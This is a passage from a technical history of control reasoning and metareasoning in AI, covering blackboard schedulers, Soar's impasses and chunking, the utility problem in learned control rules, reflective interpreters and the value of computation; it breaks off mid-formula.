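Garvey, Cornelius and Hayes-Roth (1987), in *Computational Costs Versus Benefits of Control Reasoning*, tested this by varying PROTEAN's control knowledge and measuring the total time it took to solve a problem. They also broke the total into components to see where control reasoning added time and where it saved time. Total time was the right measure because a count of actions would have left out the time spent on control reasoning. They found that control reasoning saved more time than it took. Garvey presented the results at a workshop that July, and Dodhiawala, Jagannathan and colleagues,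 in *The First Workshop on Blackboard Systems*, reported that the results showed this "conclusively."

That verdict is fair for PROTEAN but is weak evidence about other programs. PROTEAN was well suited to control reasoning because one poorly timed step could leave a helix with a huge number of possible locations, and every later step involving that helix would then take longer. A few cycles of planning could plausibly avoid a lot of computing. The group that ran the experiment had also built both BB1 and PROTEAN, and knew what control knowledge the program needed.

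A much easier task gives a different picture. Agustin Molina (1995), in *Improving Performance of Blackboard Systems*, timed BB1 on a jigsaw puzzle with 12 pieces. Four knowledge sources acted as players, each with its own share of the pieces, and another removed pieces that were in the wrong place. Leaving aside time that went mostly on updating the screen, the run took 233 seconds:

| Activity | Seconds |
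|---|---|
| Reading and changing the blackboard | 104 |
| Choosing the next action | 79 |
| Checking which knowledge sources to trigger | 36 |
| Running the knowledge sources themselves | 14 |

BB1 ran 35 actions, so it spent about 2.3 seconds choosing each one and 0.4 seconds running it, not counting changes to the blackboard. If the rest of the work on each action had taken the same time without a scheduler, choosing carefully would have had to eliminate about a third of the actions to make up for the time it took. This may be possible in a jigsaw, where a misplaced piece causes extra work later, but Agustin Molina did not check by running the puzzle without the scheduler. The puzzle also had no control knowledge sources, so these figures measure the time taken by BB1's basic machinery, not by elaborate plans.

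Some of the time BB1 spent choosing actions was due to how Hayes-Roth's group had programmed it, not to its design. Blondie-I, a simpler Dutch system modeled on BB1, spent less than 4 percent of its time choosing actions on a puzzle of the same size. The comparison is not controlled, because Blondie-I ran on a different computer, was written in a different programming language, and needed only 14 actions. But it suggests that a BB1-style scheduler could use much less computing time than BB1's own.

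Critics often complained that blackboard systems were slow. Dodhiawala and colleagues report that some thought them too slow for real-time applications, and others thought them too slow to be useful at all. Defenders at the workshop replied that current systems were fast enough and that better control knowledge could make them faster. The participants agreed that the field had no accepted way to measure performance, which made the dispute hard to settle. PROTEAN's result was the best evidence the defenders had, but it needed to be repeated on tasks where each action took little computation or the control knowledge was poor.

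### A program that diagnosed its own problem solving

In the early 1980s Victor Lesser, who had helped design Hearsay-II, and Daniel Corkill built the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed at the University of Massachusetts. It simulated a network of blackboard systems that tracked vehicles moving through an area. Each system had its own scheduler and covered only part of the area, so the systems had to exchange partial results to follow a vehicle from one part to the next.

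Vehicle tracking exposed a weakness in scheduling by data alone. Such a scheduler can judge an action only by its likely immediate results, and a strong but misleading signal can occupy it for a long time. But the program can't plan toward a goal from the start either, because the number of vehicles and where they are going are unknown. The testbed therefore generated goals from the same uncertain data as it ran. Johnson and Hayes-Roth describe an early version that pursued a goal whenever it could generate one and otherwise worked from the data. By 1987 the testbed also used plans at the meta level to control its work.

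Lesser and Eva Hudlická added a component that diagnosed faults in the testbed's own problem solving. It used a model of how the system was supposed to work, in which each event depended on earlier ones. For example, a vehicle's track depended on the vehicle's locations having been posted. Posting them required an action to run, which depended on the action's priority and on data from a sensor. When an expected result was missing, the component traced these dependencies backward to find where the process had failed.

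Suppose one system has not reported a vehicle that its neighbor detected heading toward it. The diagnosis starts from the missing track and finds that the system never combined the vehicle's locations into a track. The action that would combine them is still in the queue because other actions keep running first. Its priority is low because a setting makes the scheduler treat the sensor that supplied the data as unreliable. If the sensor is working, the remedy is to change the setting. If the sensor has failed, the setting is right and the system needs data from elsewhere.

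Hearsay-II would have responded to both situations by posting more hypotheses, because it could detect only that progress had stopped. A diagnosis gives the control component a reason to choose one remedy over another. Diagnosis also requires much more knowledge, since someone has to describe how the problem solver works as well as how vehicles move. Like ONCOCIN's rule checker, the component can find only the kinds of fault its model covers.

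Diagnosis also needs a symptom to start from. In the example, the neighbor's report indicated that a vehicle should appear. If a system posts a false track that fits all its data, no expected result is missing, so the diagnosis never begins.

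## Soar: treating every deadlock as a new problem, from 1983

Soar reasoned about control only when its rules didn't determine what to do next, and it used the same methods for this as for the task itself. BB1, by contrast, rated every action against a plan, even when the next step was clear. Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom had an experimental version of Soar running by mid-1982, and the first papers appeared in 1983.

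Soar is an architecture, a fixed system that can do different tasks when given different rules. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird wanted it to handle everything from routine jobs to open-ended problems (*Soar*, 1987). By 1987 they had run it on most of the field's standard puzzles and rebuilt parts of several expert systems in it, including NEOMYCIN.

### How Soar chooses a step

Soar treats every task as a search through possible situations, called states. Operators turn one state into another. In the eight-puzzle, for example, a three-by-three frame holds eight numbered tiles and one blank cell. Each arrangement of the tiles is a state, and each operator slides a neighboring tile into the blank.

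Soar makes each decision in two phases. In the first, all the rules whose conditions match working memory apply at once. The facts they add may make other rules match, so the process repeats until no rule adds anything new, usually in fewer than ten rounds. Unlike the interpreter in the car-repair program, Soar doesn't have to choose among matching rules. The only restriction it keeps is refractoriness, which stops a rule from applying twice to the same data.

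Some of the facts that rules add are preferences about what to do next. A preference can mark an option as acceptable, rejected, best or worst, or as better than, worse than or as good as another option. In the second phase, a fixed procedure that contains no task knowledge applies these preferences. It keeps the options that some rule marks as acceptable and no rule rejects, then removes any that rank below another option. If one is left, Soar selects it. If several are left and the preferences mark them as equally good, Soar picks one at random.

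When the procedure cannot settle on a choice, Soar has reached an impasse. The 1987 paper lists four kinds:

- **Tie.** Several options are left, and nothing ranks them or declares them equally good.
- **Conflict.** The preferences contradict each other, for example by making each of two options better than the other.
- **Rejection.** The rules reject the current choice and leave no acceptable alternative.
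- **No-change.** The preferences call for no change at all, often because Soar has selected an operator but no rule can carry it out.

In 1987 an impasse could concern an operator, a state or the whole problem space (the set of states and operators to search). Soar's current manual describes impasses over operators. One arises when Soar doesn't have enough comparisons to choose between competing operators, and another when it has selected an operator but doesn't know how to apply it. The categories have otherwise changed little. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of such designs, lists ties, conflicts, rejections and missing choices.

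Soar responds to every impasse by creating a subgoal to resolve it, and the 1987 version created goals for no other reason. Work on a subgoal can reach another impasse, in which case Soar creates a further subgoal beneath it. Soar has 52 general rules for handling impasses by default. Without these rules or other suitable knowledge, it could fall into an endless series of impasses.

### A tie between two moves

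The following example applies the 1987 paper's method to an easy position in the eight-puzzle, two moves from the goal.

| Current position | Goal |
|---|---|
| 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 |
| 7 8 4 | 8 _ 4 |
| _ 6 5 | 7 6 5 |

Suppose that Soar has rules for proposing and making moves but none for choosing between them.

1. The rules propose two operators, sliding the 7 down and sliding the 6 left. Both are acceptable and nothing ranks them, so Soar reaches a tie.
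2. Soar creates a subgoal and records in working memory that these two moves have tied. Default rules propose evaluating each move. They also declare the two evaluations equally good to start with, because otherwise the choice of which to do first would cause another tie.
3. Suppose Soar starts with the 7. No rule gives the value of this move directly, which causes a no-change impasse and a second subgoal. Here Soar tries the move on an internal copy of the board. An evaluation rule finds that the 7 has gone from a wrong cell to its correct one and gives the move a value of 1.
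4. Soar evaluates the other move in the same way. The 6 was already in its correct cell and has left it, so this move gets −1.
5. Another rule compares the two values and adds a preference for sliding the 7. This breaks the tie and ends the subgoal, and Soar makes the move on the real board.

Soar's official tutorial still resolves a tie this way, using one evaluation operator for each of the tied moves.

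By repeating these steps, Soar always takes the move that scores best at the moment, a method known as hill climbing. This behavior follows from having a way to score positions and a rule that prefers higher scores, so nobody has to program it as a procedure. If Soar can recognize only the finished puzzle, the same machinery produces depth-first search, which follows one line of moves as far as it goes before trying another. Newell and colleagues thought this mattered because a program has to rely on general methods like these when it has no more specialized knowledge to use.

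### Turning the answer into a rule

When a subgoal ends, Soar stores the result as a new rule, called a chunk. It starts from the result and works back, through the rules that produced it, to facts that existed before the subgoal. Those facts become the chunk's conditions and the result becomes its action. Soar also replaces the internal labels for particular tiles and cells with variables, so that the chunk can match others. If the user has turned on learning for every subgoal, the example produces a chunk for each evaluation and one for the comparison. The last of these says roughly:

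*If one move would slide a tile into its correct cell, and another would slide a tile out of its correct cell, then prefer the first move.*

The chunk does not test for the numbers 7 and 6, because no rule in the subgoals did, and it does not depend on the other tiles. It should therefore select the next move without an impasse. The blank is now where the 8 belongs, and the 1 and the 7 are already in place, so sliding the 8 is better than sliding either of them, and it completes the puzzle.

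On a longer puzzle, Soar examined 20 positions without learning. With learning, it examined 15, because chunks from the early moves helped with later ones, and when it repeated the puzzle it examined 10. When it had first learned on a completely different eight-puzzle, it examined 16 instead of the original 20. However, the evaluation was only a rough guide to the best move, and the chunks preserved the bad choices it led to as well as the good ones.

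Newell and colleagues also tried the method on a much larger task. They used Soar to rebuild part of R1, an expert system with about 3,300 rules that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. They varied the number of hand-written rules for controlling the search and counted the decisions that one small order required.

| Hand-written control rules | Decisions without learning | Decisions while learning | Chunks learned | Decisions when repeating the order |
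|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 59 | 7 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 14 | 7 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 12 | 7 |

Two control rules removed most of the search, so a little control knowledge could be very effective. The figures in the last column come from repeating an order Soar had just completed, so they mostly show that it could reuse stored answers. The drop from 1,731 to 485 is stronger evidence that its learning was general, because it happened during the first attempt.

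### What an impasse can detect

Impasses give Soar a simple and reliable way to monitor its own reasoning. Unlike Hearsay-II's check for stalled progress, an impasse shows which choice is causing trouble and, in a tie, which options are competing. Detecting one takes almost no extra computation, because the decision procedure has to check for a clear winner anyway.

But an impasse shows only that preferences are missing or contradictory. If a rule wrongly marked sliding the 6 as the best move, Soar would make the move without reaching an impasse. It would also miss a good option that no rule had proposed, because the decision procedure treats any option as unacceptable unless a rule marks it acceptable. This is a form of Reiter's closed-world assumption. Newell and colleagues acknowledged that an unmentioned option could be better than all the others, but the procedure had to assume something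 to reach a decision.

A Soar version of the car-repair program would therefore reach an impasse over the empty tank but not over the seized engine. Even when Soar detects a tie, it may be unable to evaluate the tied options. A default rule then declares them all equally good, and Soar picks one at random.

Learning can weaken this kind of monitoring. Each chunk removes an occasion when Soar would have stopped to work something out. If the chunk is too general, Soar may proceed with a mistake where it would previously have reached an impasse. The 1987 paper listed recovery from such errors among the major abilities Soar still lacked. Chunking could add rules but not change or delete them.

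Soar also could not inspect its own rules, whereas TEIRESIAS could read MYCIN's. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, explain that a subgoal could use everything in working memory and apply any matching rule, but could not read the rules themselves. A Soar program could reason about which move to make next, but could not search its memory for a wrong or slow rule.

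### When learning made Soar slower

The results for the eight-puzzle and R1 are counts of positions and decisions, not times. Each decision also requires matching, which means testing whether the rules' conditions hold. Tambe and colleagues measured the computing effort this takes in eight tasks. In the table, a value above 1 in the last column means that learning increased the total time spent on matching.

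| Task | Reduction in actions | Match time after learning, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-puzzle | 6.53-fold | 1.01 |
| Two queens | 5.21-fold | 3.1 |
| Grid | 13.54-fold | 1.2 |
| Magic square | 6.59-fold | 4.0 |
| Syllogisms | 11.59-fold | 0.10 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.20-fold | 0.19 |
| Water jugs | 9.13-fold | 0.19 |
| Farmer | 11.09-fold | 0.20 |

An action here is a single change that a rule makes to working memory. Learning greatly reduced the number of actions in every task, but total match time rose in four of them, only slightly in the eight-puzzle. In the magic-square task, which involves placing numbers so that the lines have equal sums, each action took about 25 times as long as before. The slowdown came from a few rules that were extremely slow to match, not from the number of rules, since Soar had learned only five chunks.

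The researchers found only these four among the several dozen tasks in the project's history. Such slowdowns were therefore uncommon, but they could be severe, and nothing in Soar prevented them. They are an example of the utility problem, in which learned control knowledge takes more time to consult than it saves.

The grid task shows the cause. Soar had to find a route between two points four steps apart, and its working memory listed each point as "connected" to its four neighbors. Soar considered four connections at each step while solving the problem. The resulting chunk was roughly a rule that Soar should take the first step of any chain of four connections leading to the destination.

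To test this rule, the matcher (the code that compares rules with working memory) has to follow every possible chain. There are 4 chains of one connection, 16 of two, 64 of three and 256 of four. That makes 340 partial matches, which the researchers call tokens, in a single step. For a route of p steps on an unbounded grid, the number is:

(4^(p+1) − 4) / 3

The search had moved from problem solving, where control rules could guide it or stop it early, into the matcher, which always looked for every possible match. Soar could reason about any difficult decision, but it could not use that reasoning to control the matcher, which was now the slow part of the program.

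Other learning programs of the time, such as PRODIGY, estimated how much computation each rule would take and save, and discarded those that did not seem worthwhile. Tambe and colleagues rejected this approach for Soar. Soar could not make the estimates itself because it could not inspect its rules. They also did not want to build the judgment into the fixed machinery, because a case would eventually arise that the designers had not foreseen, and Soar could not overrule a fixed procedure. They gave the example of a time limit on matching, which might block a rule that controls an important device during an emergency.

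### Restricting what rules can express

To fix this, they allowed only one value for each attribute. A point on the grid, which previously had four neighbors under the single attribute "connected," now had one neighbor under each of the attributes "up," "down," "left" and "right." The chunk for a route that went up, right, up and right then had only one chain to follow and needed four partial matches. With this restriction, the work of matching a chunk grows at most in proportion to the number of its conditions.

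However, each new chunk works for only one pattern of moves, so Soar has to learn 25 of them to reach all the destinations that the old, general chunk covered. Even so, the 25 chunks need about 100 partial matches in total, compared with 340 for the old one. For ten-step routes, the totals are 1,210 and about 1.4 million. Most of the old chunk's matching was wasted on finding different routes to the same destinations.

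Tambe and colleagues then timed whole runs instead of matching alone. With the original representation, learning increased the time for the magic-square task from 13.9 to 18.7 seconds. With the restricted one, learning cut it from 12.6 to 2.7 seconds. In the eight-puzzle, the restricted version needed 86 chunks to cover the same situations as 11 of the original kind, but after learning them it took 8.9 seconds instead of 34.6. To address the objection that learning so many extra chunks would itself take too long, the researchers gave both versions 20 random eight-puzzles with learning on throughout, and the restricted version was faster on every one.

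The restriction does not always save work. If each destination has only one route, as in a search from the top of a branching tree to each of its ends, the specific chunks together can take as much matching as the general one. Their advantage then is that the matching work grows gradually as Soar learns each route, whereas the general chunk adds it all at once.

Builders also had to organize sets as lists or other structures and write operators to go through the items one by one. Tambe and colleagues tested how hard this was by converting the Soar version of R1, which had about 450 rules. The work took about two person-days, not the week or two they had expected. R1 was an easy case because it used only four unstructured sets and had never produced chunks that were slow to match. They expected some other programs to be harder to convert.

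### Ten thousand learned rules

Even if each chunk takes little computation, thousands of them might still slow a program down. Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell (1992), in *Learning 10,000 Chunks*, tested this with Dispatcher-Soar, a program that worked out how to get messages to people in an organization. A typical request was to reach everyone involved in marketing for a certain project. The program had to find suitable communication links by querying an outside database that described 61 people.

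Dispatcher-Soar started with 1,819 rules and learned 10,112 more while solving 200 randomly generated problems. This was by far the largest number of rules that any AI program had learned, according to Doorenbos and colleagues, and earlier results suggested that matching so many would take a great deal of computation. But over about 65,000 decisions, the number of partial matches per decision did not rise and, if anything, fell slightly.

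The researchers could not explain this. The network that the matcher used to store conditions had grown eightfold, roughly in line with the number of rules, so the new rules apparently had not shared most of their conditions with old ones, which would have let the matcher test them together. The rules also contained some conditions that were difficult to match, and they did sometimes match, so neither easy conditions nor unused rules could explain the result.

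The time per decision did increase as the program learned the 10,000 rules, from about 1.28 seconds to about 1.75 (37 percent). That time included matching, building chunks and recording what the program did, and the researchers did not know which of these caused the increase. A count of partial matches is useful for comparing programs on different computers, but it can miss a real slowdown.

The learning probably still saved time overall. At the slower speed, a problem takes less total time if it needs at least 27 percent fewer decisions than before. The number of decisions Dispatcher-Soar needed on ten separate test problems fell sharply at first and then more slowly. Almost all of the last problems in the main series were also short.

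The Dispatcher-Soar result is consistent with the findings on expensive chunks, because a single rule with an enormous number of partial matches can slow a program down even though 10,000 ordinary rules may do little harm. The experiment is good evidence that a growing store of rules need not overwhelm the matcher, but it covered one program on one kind of task. Robert Doorenbos later took Dispatcher-Soar to 113,938 chunks and ran Soar in six other fields, learning more than 100,000 chunks in each. By then, improvements had made the matching method about a hundred times faster.

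### Bounding the cost, and forgetting

Kim and Rosenbloom (1996) found a way to limit the work needed to match each learned rule without restricting what the rule could express. They compared the search needed to match a learned rule with the search in the original problem solving. Chunking had usually left out the control rules that kept the original search narrow. It also flattened the reasoning into one long list of conditions, so the matcher had to combine facts that the program had originally handled separately.

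The researchers kept both the control rules and the structure of the original reasoning in what Soar learned. On a series of grid problems, the average time was 0.46 seconds without learning, 1.42 seconds with flattened rules, which lacked that structure, and 0.34 seconds with structured ones. Both kinds of rules included the control rules, so the difference between them came from the structure. In the magic-square task, a flattened rule produced over eight million partial matches and the computer ran out of memory. With structured rules, the average time fell from 4.51 to 0.50 seconds. They worked on a close variant of chunking and had to extend the matcher to handle rules with internal structure.

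Another approach was to make Soar forget chunks it didn't use. Kennedy and De Jong (2003), in *Characteristics of Long-term Learning in Soar*, counted how often Soar used its chunks when solving simple physics problems, learning to classify chess endings, and controlling a simulated tank. It never used about half of them (42 to 54 percent). In the tank simulation, they deleted any chunk that Soar had not used for 5,000 decisions. Over ten runs, this significantly reduced the total time Soar took to choose its actions.

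Deleting a chunk was fairly safe, because Soar kept its original rules and could work out the lost answer again. Deleting a rarely used but important original rule would have been riskier, since nothing could replace it. Builders of language-model agents with growing memories also have to decide what to keep.

Kennedy and De Jong had to delete the chunks through Soar's user interface, because Soar's designers had deliberately kept this information from its reasoning. They therefore monitored and controlled the memory from outside the program. Other Soar researchers also told them that many ran it with learning turned off. Those researchers mostly wanted to model how people solve problems, and chunking made the program's behavior hard to understand.

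### Soar's later applications

Soar outlasted the expert systems. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes Soar and ACT-R as the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. ACT-R puts more emphasis on modeling human thought and its links to the brain. Soar's developers have added visual and spatial reasoning, separate long-term memories for general facts and past experiences, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts choices according to rewards. But impasses remain central. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), Soar still automatically creates a substate, the current equivalent of a subgoal, when its rules cannot determine how to continue.

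*Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) describes a later Soar program that learns words through conversation with an instructor. It links a word such as "red" to a symbol in its perception system. For a new verb, it has to learn how to carry out the action, which it works out from its record of the interaction with the instructor. Chunking then turns the result into rules that the program can apply later.

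*CogRec* (2025) combines Soar with a language model to recommend items to users. When Soar's rules are insufficient for a decision, it sends a description of the impasse to the language model. Chunking then stores the answer as a permanent, general rule. This is a sensible way to decide when to consult a slower source of knowledge, and the stored rules are easier to examine than the model's weights. But if the model gives a confident wrong answer, Soar may learn a rule that prevents the same impasse from recurring, so it never queries the model about that decision again.

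### Metacognition as ordinary reasoning

Laird and Rosenbloom returned to the subject with two other researchers on cognitive architectures in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025). They started from the Common Model, a general outline of what Soar, ACT-R and similar designs have in common. It covered routine thinking, and they wanted to add reasoning about one's own thinking.

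Some architectures follow Nelson and Narens by putting separate meta-level modules above the ordinary ones. Laird and colleagues propose using the same mechanisms for both levels. On their account, an agent reasons at the meta level whenever the facts it is considering in working memory are about its own thinking. Soar already does this in a subgoal. If it has no clear next move in a chess game, it records that fact, tries the possible moves on internal copies of the board, and returns to the game when it has chosen one.

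The proposal adds three kinds of information to the Common Model. Each part of the architecture would report its current state, such as a failed memory search or low confidence in a result. A record of past experiences would let the agent review earlier reasoning. The agent could also represent imagined situations without confusing them with the real one. Soar already has versions of all three, although its state reports are less extensive than the proposal allows.

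These reports could start a check even when the agent has an answer. For example, a player of the word game Wordle thinks of "tripe." There is no impasse, because memory has supplied a valid five-letter word, but the reports show that the word is uncommon and yet very familiar. The player concludes that it was probably a previous answer and tries something else.

An agent would still be unable to inspect the rules in its long-term memory, as in 1987. Laird and colleagues accept that this limits what an agent can learn about itself, but argue that it keeps processing efficient and fits what is known about human memory. An agent could still learn about its abilities indirectly, by watching the results of its actions, remembering earlier attempts or listening to others. They illustrate the design with examples but report no experiments, so it is unclear how often such an agent would catch its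 mistakes or how much time the checking would take.

Another of its examples is a one-armed robot that puts leftovers in a refrigerator. The robot opens the door, puts in one item, closes the door, and repeats the sequence for the next item. Every step succeeds, so nothing in the robot's own processing indicates a problem. The robot reviews its memory of the task only after an instructor tells it to improve, and it then learns to leave the door open between items.

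## What it costs to reason about reasoning, 1982 to 1995

PROTEAN saved time by planning its own work, but that result came from only one program. From the early 1980s, other researchers looked for general ways to calculate whether metareasoning would save more effort than it took.

### When choosing is worth the effort

In 1983 Jeffrey Rosenschein and Vineet Singh, of Stanford, analyzed one of the simplest cases, in which a program has two methods for solving a problem and can try them in either order, moving to the second if the first fails. W is the difference in expected cost between the two orders.

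Suppose a car has one fault, in either the electrical system or the fuel system. Checking the electrics takes 10 minutes and has a 60 percent chance of finding it. Checking the fuel system takes 40 minutes and has a 40 percent chance. A mechanic who starts with the electrics needs 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 26 minutes on average, and one who starts with the fuel system needs 40 + 0.6 × 10 = 46. The difference, W, is 20 minutes. A mechanic who tosses a coin to choose the order needs 36 minutes on average, W/2 more than with the better order.

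Now suppose the mechanic first spends some effort e, also in minutes, working out which order is better, and has a chance f(e) of getting it right. A wrong choice adds W, so the expected total is 26 + (1 − f(e))W + e. Subtracting this from 36 gives the saving over a random choice:

W/2 − (1 − f(e))W − e = (2f(e) − 1)W/2 − e

If each extra minute of thought improves the odds by less than the one before, the net saving is greatest when one more minute of thought saves exactly one minute. Setting the derivative of the net saving to zero gives f′(e) = 1/W.

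For example, if f(e) = 1 − exp(−e)/2, then f starts at 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and approaches 1 as e grows. The best effort is ln(W/2), or about 2.3 minutes when W = 20.

| Effort spent choosing | Chance of choosing correctly | Saving over a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 82% | 5.3 |
| 2.3 | 95% | 6.7 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 4.9 |
| 12 | almost 100% | −2.0 |

The mechanic does best by accepting a 5 percent chance of error. A perfect choice can save only W/2, or 10 minutes, so spending 12 minutes on it is bound to lose time. If W is 2 minutes or less, no effort spent choosing is worthwhile. The choice matters least when the two methods take nearly the same time, though that may be when it is hardest to make.

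Comparing metareasoning with a coin toss overstates its benefit, because most programs have a sensible default order. If the default is right 90 percent of the time, and thinking removes the remaining errors at the same rate as before, the best amount of time to spend thinking falls to about 0.7 minutes, and the saving falls to about 0.3 minutes. This may help explain why meta-rules did so little for MYCIN, whose builders had already put many of its rules and conditions in a reasonable order.

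### Learned rules that cost more than they save

Most programs make the same kinds of choice many times, so they can learn a rule for a choice once and reuse it. They must then check the rule at every similar choice, including those where it doesn't apply, which can lead to the utility problem, as it did with Soar's expensive chunks. The best-known work on the problem concerned PRODIGY, a planning program from Carnegie Mellon University.

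Jaime Carbonell and Steven Minton designed PRODIGY to study how learning could improve planning. PRODIGY works backward from a goal, looking for actions that would achieve it and then for ways to meet those actions' conditions. *Integrating Planning and Learning* (Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a drill press. To drill a hole, the press needs a twist drill in its holder and a small guiding spot on the metal. Only a different bit, the spot drill, can make that spot. A planner that puts the twist drill in first has to take it out again to make the spot. A useful control rule would have the planner make the spot first.

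PRODIGY made four kinds of decision: which partial plan to extend, which goal to work on, which action to use, and which objects to use it on. Control rules could select, reject or prefer options for any of these decisions. The program learned rules through explanation-based learning. It picked an instructive choice from a record of its own work, such as a choice that had failed or had undone an earlier result. It then used its knowledge of the task and of its own planning method to prove why the choice had turned out that way, and generalized the proof into a rule. Another step, called compression, simplified the rule so that it was quicker to check.

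Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, stated the principle that the total benefit of applying such knowledge must outweigh the total cost of testing whether it applies. Minton turned this into a formula, which a set of lecture notes, *Explanation-Based Learning*, gives as:

Utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average match cost

The frequency is the share of checks in which the rule applies. Suppose a rule applies in one check out of 20 and saves 200 milliseconds each time it does. It saves an average of 10 milliseconds per check, so it is worth keeping if a check takes 4 milliseconds but not if it takes 15. Rules that almost match are especially wasteful, according to the notes, because the program tests most of their conditions before it finds one that fails.

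PRODIGY used the example that had produced a rule to estimate how much time the rule would save, and measured the time spent matching the rule as it ran. It dropped the rule once the total matching time exceeded the total estimated saving. *Learning Search Control Knowledge* (Zito-Wolf, 1991), a review of Minton's 1988 book, reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20 percent of the rules it generated.

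Minton tested PRODIGY on stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. It ran two to three times as fast with learned rules as without them, close to its speed with rules written by hand. Minton also found that PRODIGY's performance depended critically on both compression and the utility test. So most of the rules it learned were not worth consulting, and it needed a way to identify them.

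Zito-Wolf admired the work but questioned how far the results would extend. Good control rules cut the number of options at each step, so they should help more as problems get longer. Minton's results showed a steady gain, but it did not clearly grow with problem length. All three tasks were simple and artificial. Minton had also arranged the training problems in order of difficulty, because PRODIGY learned overly specific rules from complicated examples. Compression relied on knowledge that someone had to supply for each task.

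Oren Etzioni argued in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (1990) that PRODIGY did well when its explanations were nonrecursive, meaning that they did not reach a goal by way of another goal of the same kind. Clearing a block in the middle of a stack is a recursive goal, because the planner must first clear the block on top of it, and so on upward. A rule learned from a stack of three blocks may be useless for a stack of five. Etzioni's program STATIC generated nonrecursive rules by analyzing the task description, without solving any training problems, and outperformed PRODIGY on several tasks.

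### A stricter test, and what it took

Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, found two faults in PRODIGY's utility test. It estimated a rule's savings from a single example, which may not be typical, and it evaluated each rule separately from the others. Suppose two rules both steer the planner away from the same dead end, which would waste 100 milliseconds, and each takes 60 milliseconds to check. Either rule alone saves a net 40 milliseconds. Together they take 120 milliseconds to save 100, but a test that counts the full saving for each rule keeps both. Gratch and DeJong reported that such errors could make a planner up to ten times slower than it was before learning any rules.

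Their program, COMPOSER, checked a new rule's conditions during planning without applying the rule. Afterward it worked out which parts of the search the rule would have avoided, and compared the time this would have saved with the time spent checking. It adopted a rule only when the evidence from several problems met a 90 percent confidence requirement. It then discarded its statistics on the other candidates, because the new rule might have changed how useful they were.

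Gratch and DeJong compared five ways of deciding which rules to keep. They gave each 100 training problems and timed the resulting planner on 100 new ones. COMPOSER's planners were the fastest on all three tasks. On one task, BIN-WORLD, it adopted no rules, which was right because learning under the other criteria made planning slower. The results also counted against Etzioni's theory, because a version of PRODIGY that kept only nonrecursive rules did worse than COMPOSER. But earlier studies had already found harmful learning on two of the three tasks, so the comparison shows that PRODIGY's test could fail badly, but not how often it did.

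COMPOSER's cautious evaluation took time because the program had to keep checking a rule's conditions without yet getting any benefit from the rule. A still stricter method, based on a program called PALO, needed so many examples that the researchers stopped its trials when it adopted its first rule or reached 10,000 problems.

In *Simple Selection of Utile Control Rules in Speedup Learning*, Holder and Chaudhry instead kept every rule. They counted the matching steps their program needed on test problems after each training problem. In a simple language parser, the count rose after the first training problem, fell to its lowest point after the fourth, and then climbed steadily. The lowest point came after fewer than five training problems in every task they studied. The early rules covered common situations, while later ones mostly covered incidental details of the training problems. A program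 could therefore stop learning early instead of estimating utility, but Holder and Chaudhry had no theory to predict when it should stop. Their method needed fewer training problems, but it also needed a separate set of test problems to find the lowest point.

### Deciding how long to decide

Each of these methods also takes effort that needs to be justified. To use the formula for the two car checks, a mechanic must estimate W and f(e), which takes time, and must decide how long to work on the estimate. Making that decision also takes deliberation, which has its own best length, so the same question arises at every further level.

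Programs usually stopped the regress of reasoning about reasoning with a fixed procedure at some level, such as PROTEAN's standing preference for control actions or Soar's random choice among options it could not evaluate. A fixed procedure takes little time and always ends the regress, but the program cannot overrule it when it is wrong.

Brian Smith took nearly the opposite approach in his 1982 doctoral thesis at MIT, with a programming language called 3-Lisp. An interpreter is a program that runs another program. Smith's interpreter was itself written in 3-Lisp, so a second copy could run the first, a third could run the second, and so on without end, forming what is called the reflective tower. An ordinary procedure runs at the bottom of the tower, while a reflective procedure runs one level up, where it receives the interpreter's current state as data: the expression it is working on,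 the values of the variables, and what remains to be done. The reflective procedure can inspect or change any of these and then let the lower level continue.

A program would never finish if the computer ran every level of the infinite tower. If each interpreter needed ten steps to carry out one step of the level below, three levels would make the program a thousand times slower. The computer can avoid this because at any moment a program has used only a finite number of levels in an unusual way. Above those, every interpreter does exactly what the standard one does, so the computer can run that code directly and create a new level only when a reflective procedure calls for it.

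Smith gave an exact meaning to a program that can examine itself at any level, and showed that an infinite series of levels need not take infinite time to run. But 3-Lisp provides no way to judge when going up a level is worthwhile. A mechanic with a reflective tower could think about which checks to run, or about how to make that choice, but would still need some other way to decide when to stop thinking and start work.

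Finding the ideal amount of metareasoning at each step is not realistic either. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) pointed out that the meta-level problem is often harder than the problem it is meant to help with. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) later proved that three basic versions of the meta-level problem are computationally hard, and argued that most real metareasoning systems would have to deal with these versions.

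### The value of one more step

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, at the University of California, Berkeley, treated each step of thinking as an action and settled for a quick estimate of its value. That value is the expected improvement in the action the program will finally choose, minus the loss from the time the step takes. The program keeps taking the step with the highest estimated value until no step has a positive value, and then it acts.

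Suppose a game program rates its best move at 5 points and a rival move at 4. Examining the rival further has a 25 percent chance of raising its rating to 7 and a 75 percent chance of lowering it to 3. If the rating falls, the program plays its original move and gains nothing. If it rises, the program switches and gains 2 points. The expected benefit is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 points, so the examination is worthwhile if the time it takes is worth less than 0.5 points. If the new rating could only be 3.5 or 4.5, the benefit would be zero, because the program would play its original move either way.

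In general, let α be the rating of the current best move and p(x) the probability density of the rival's new rating x. The expected benefit is then:

∫ (x − α) p(x) dx, taken over all x greater than α

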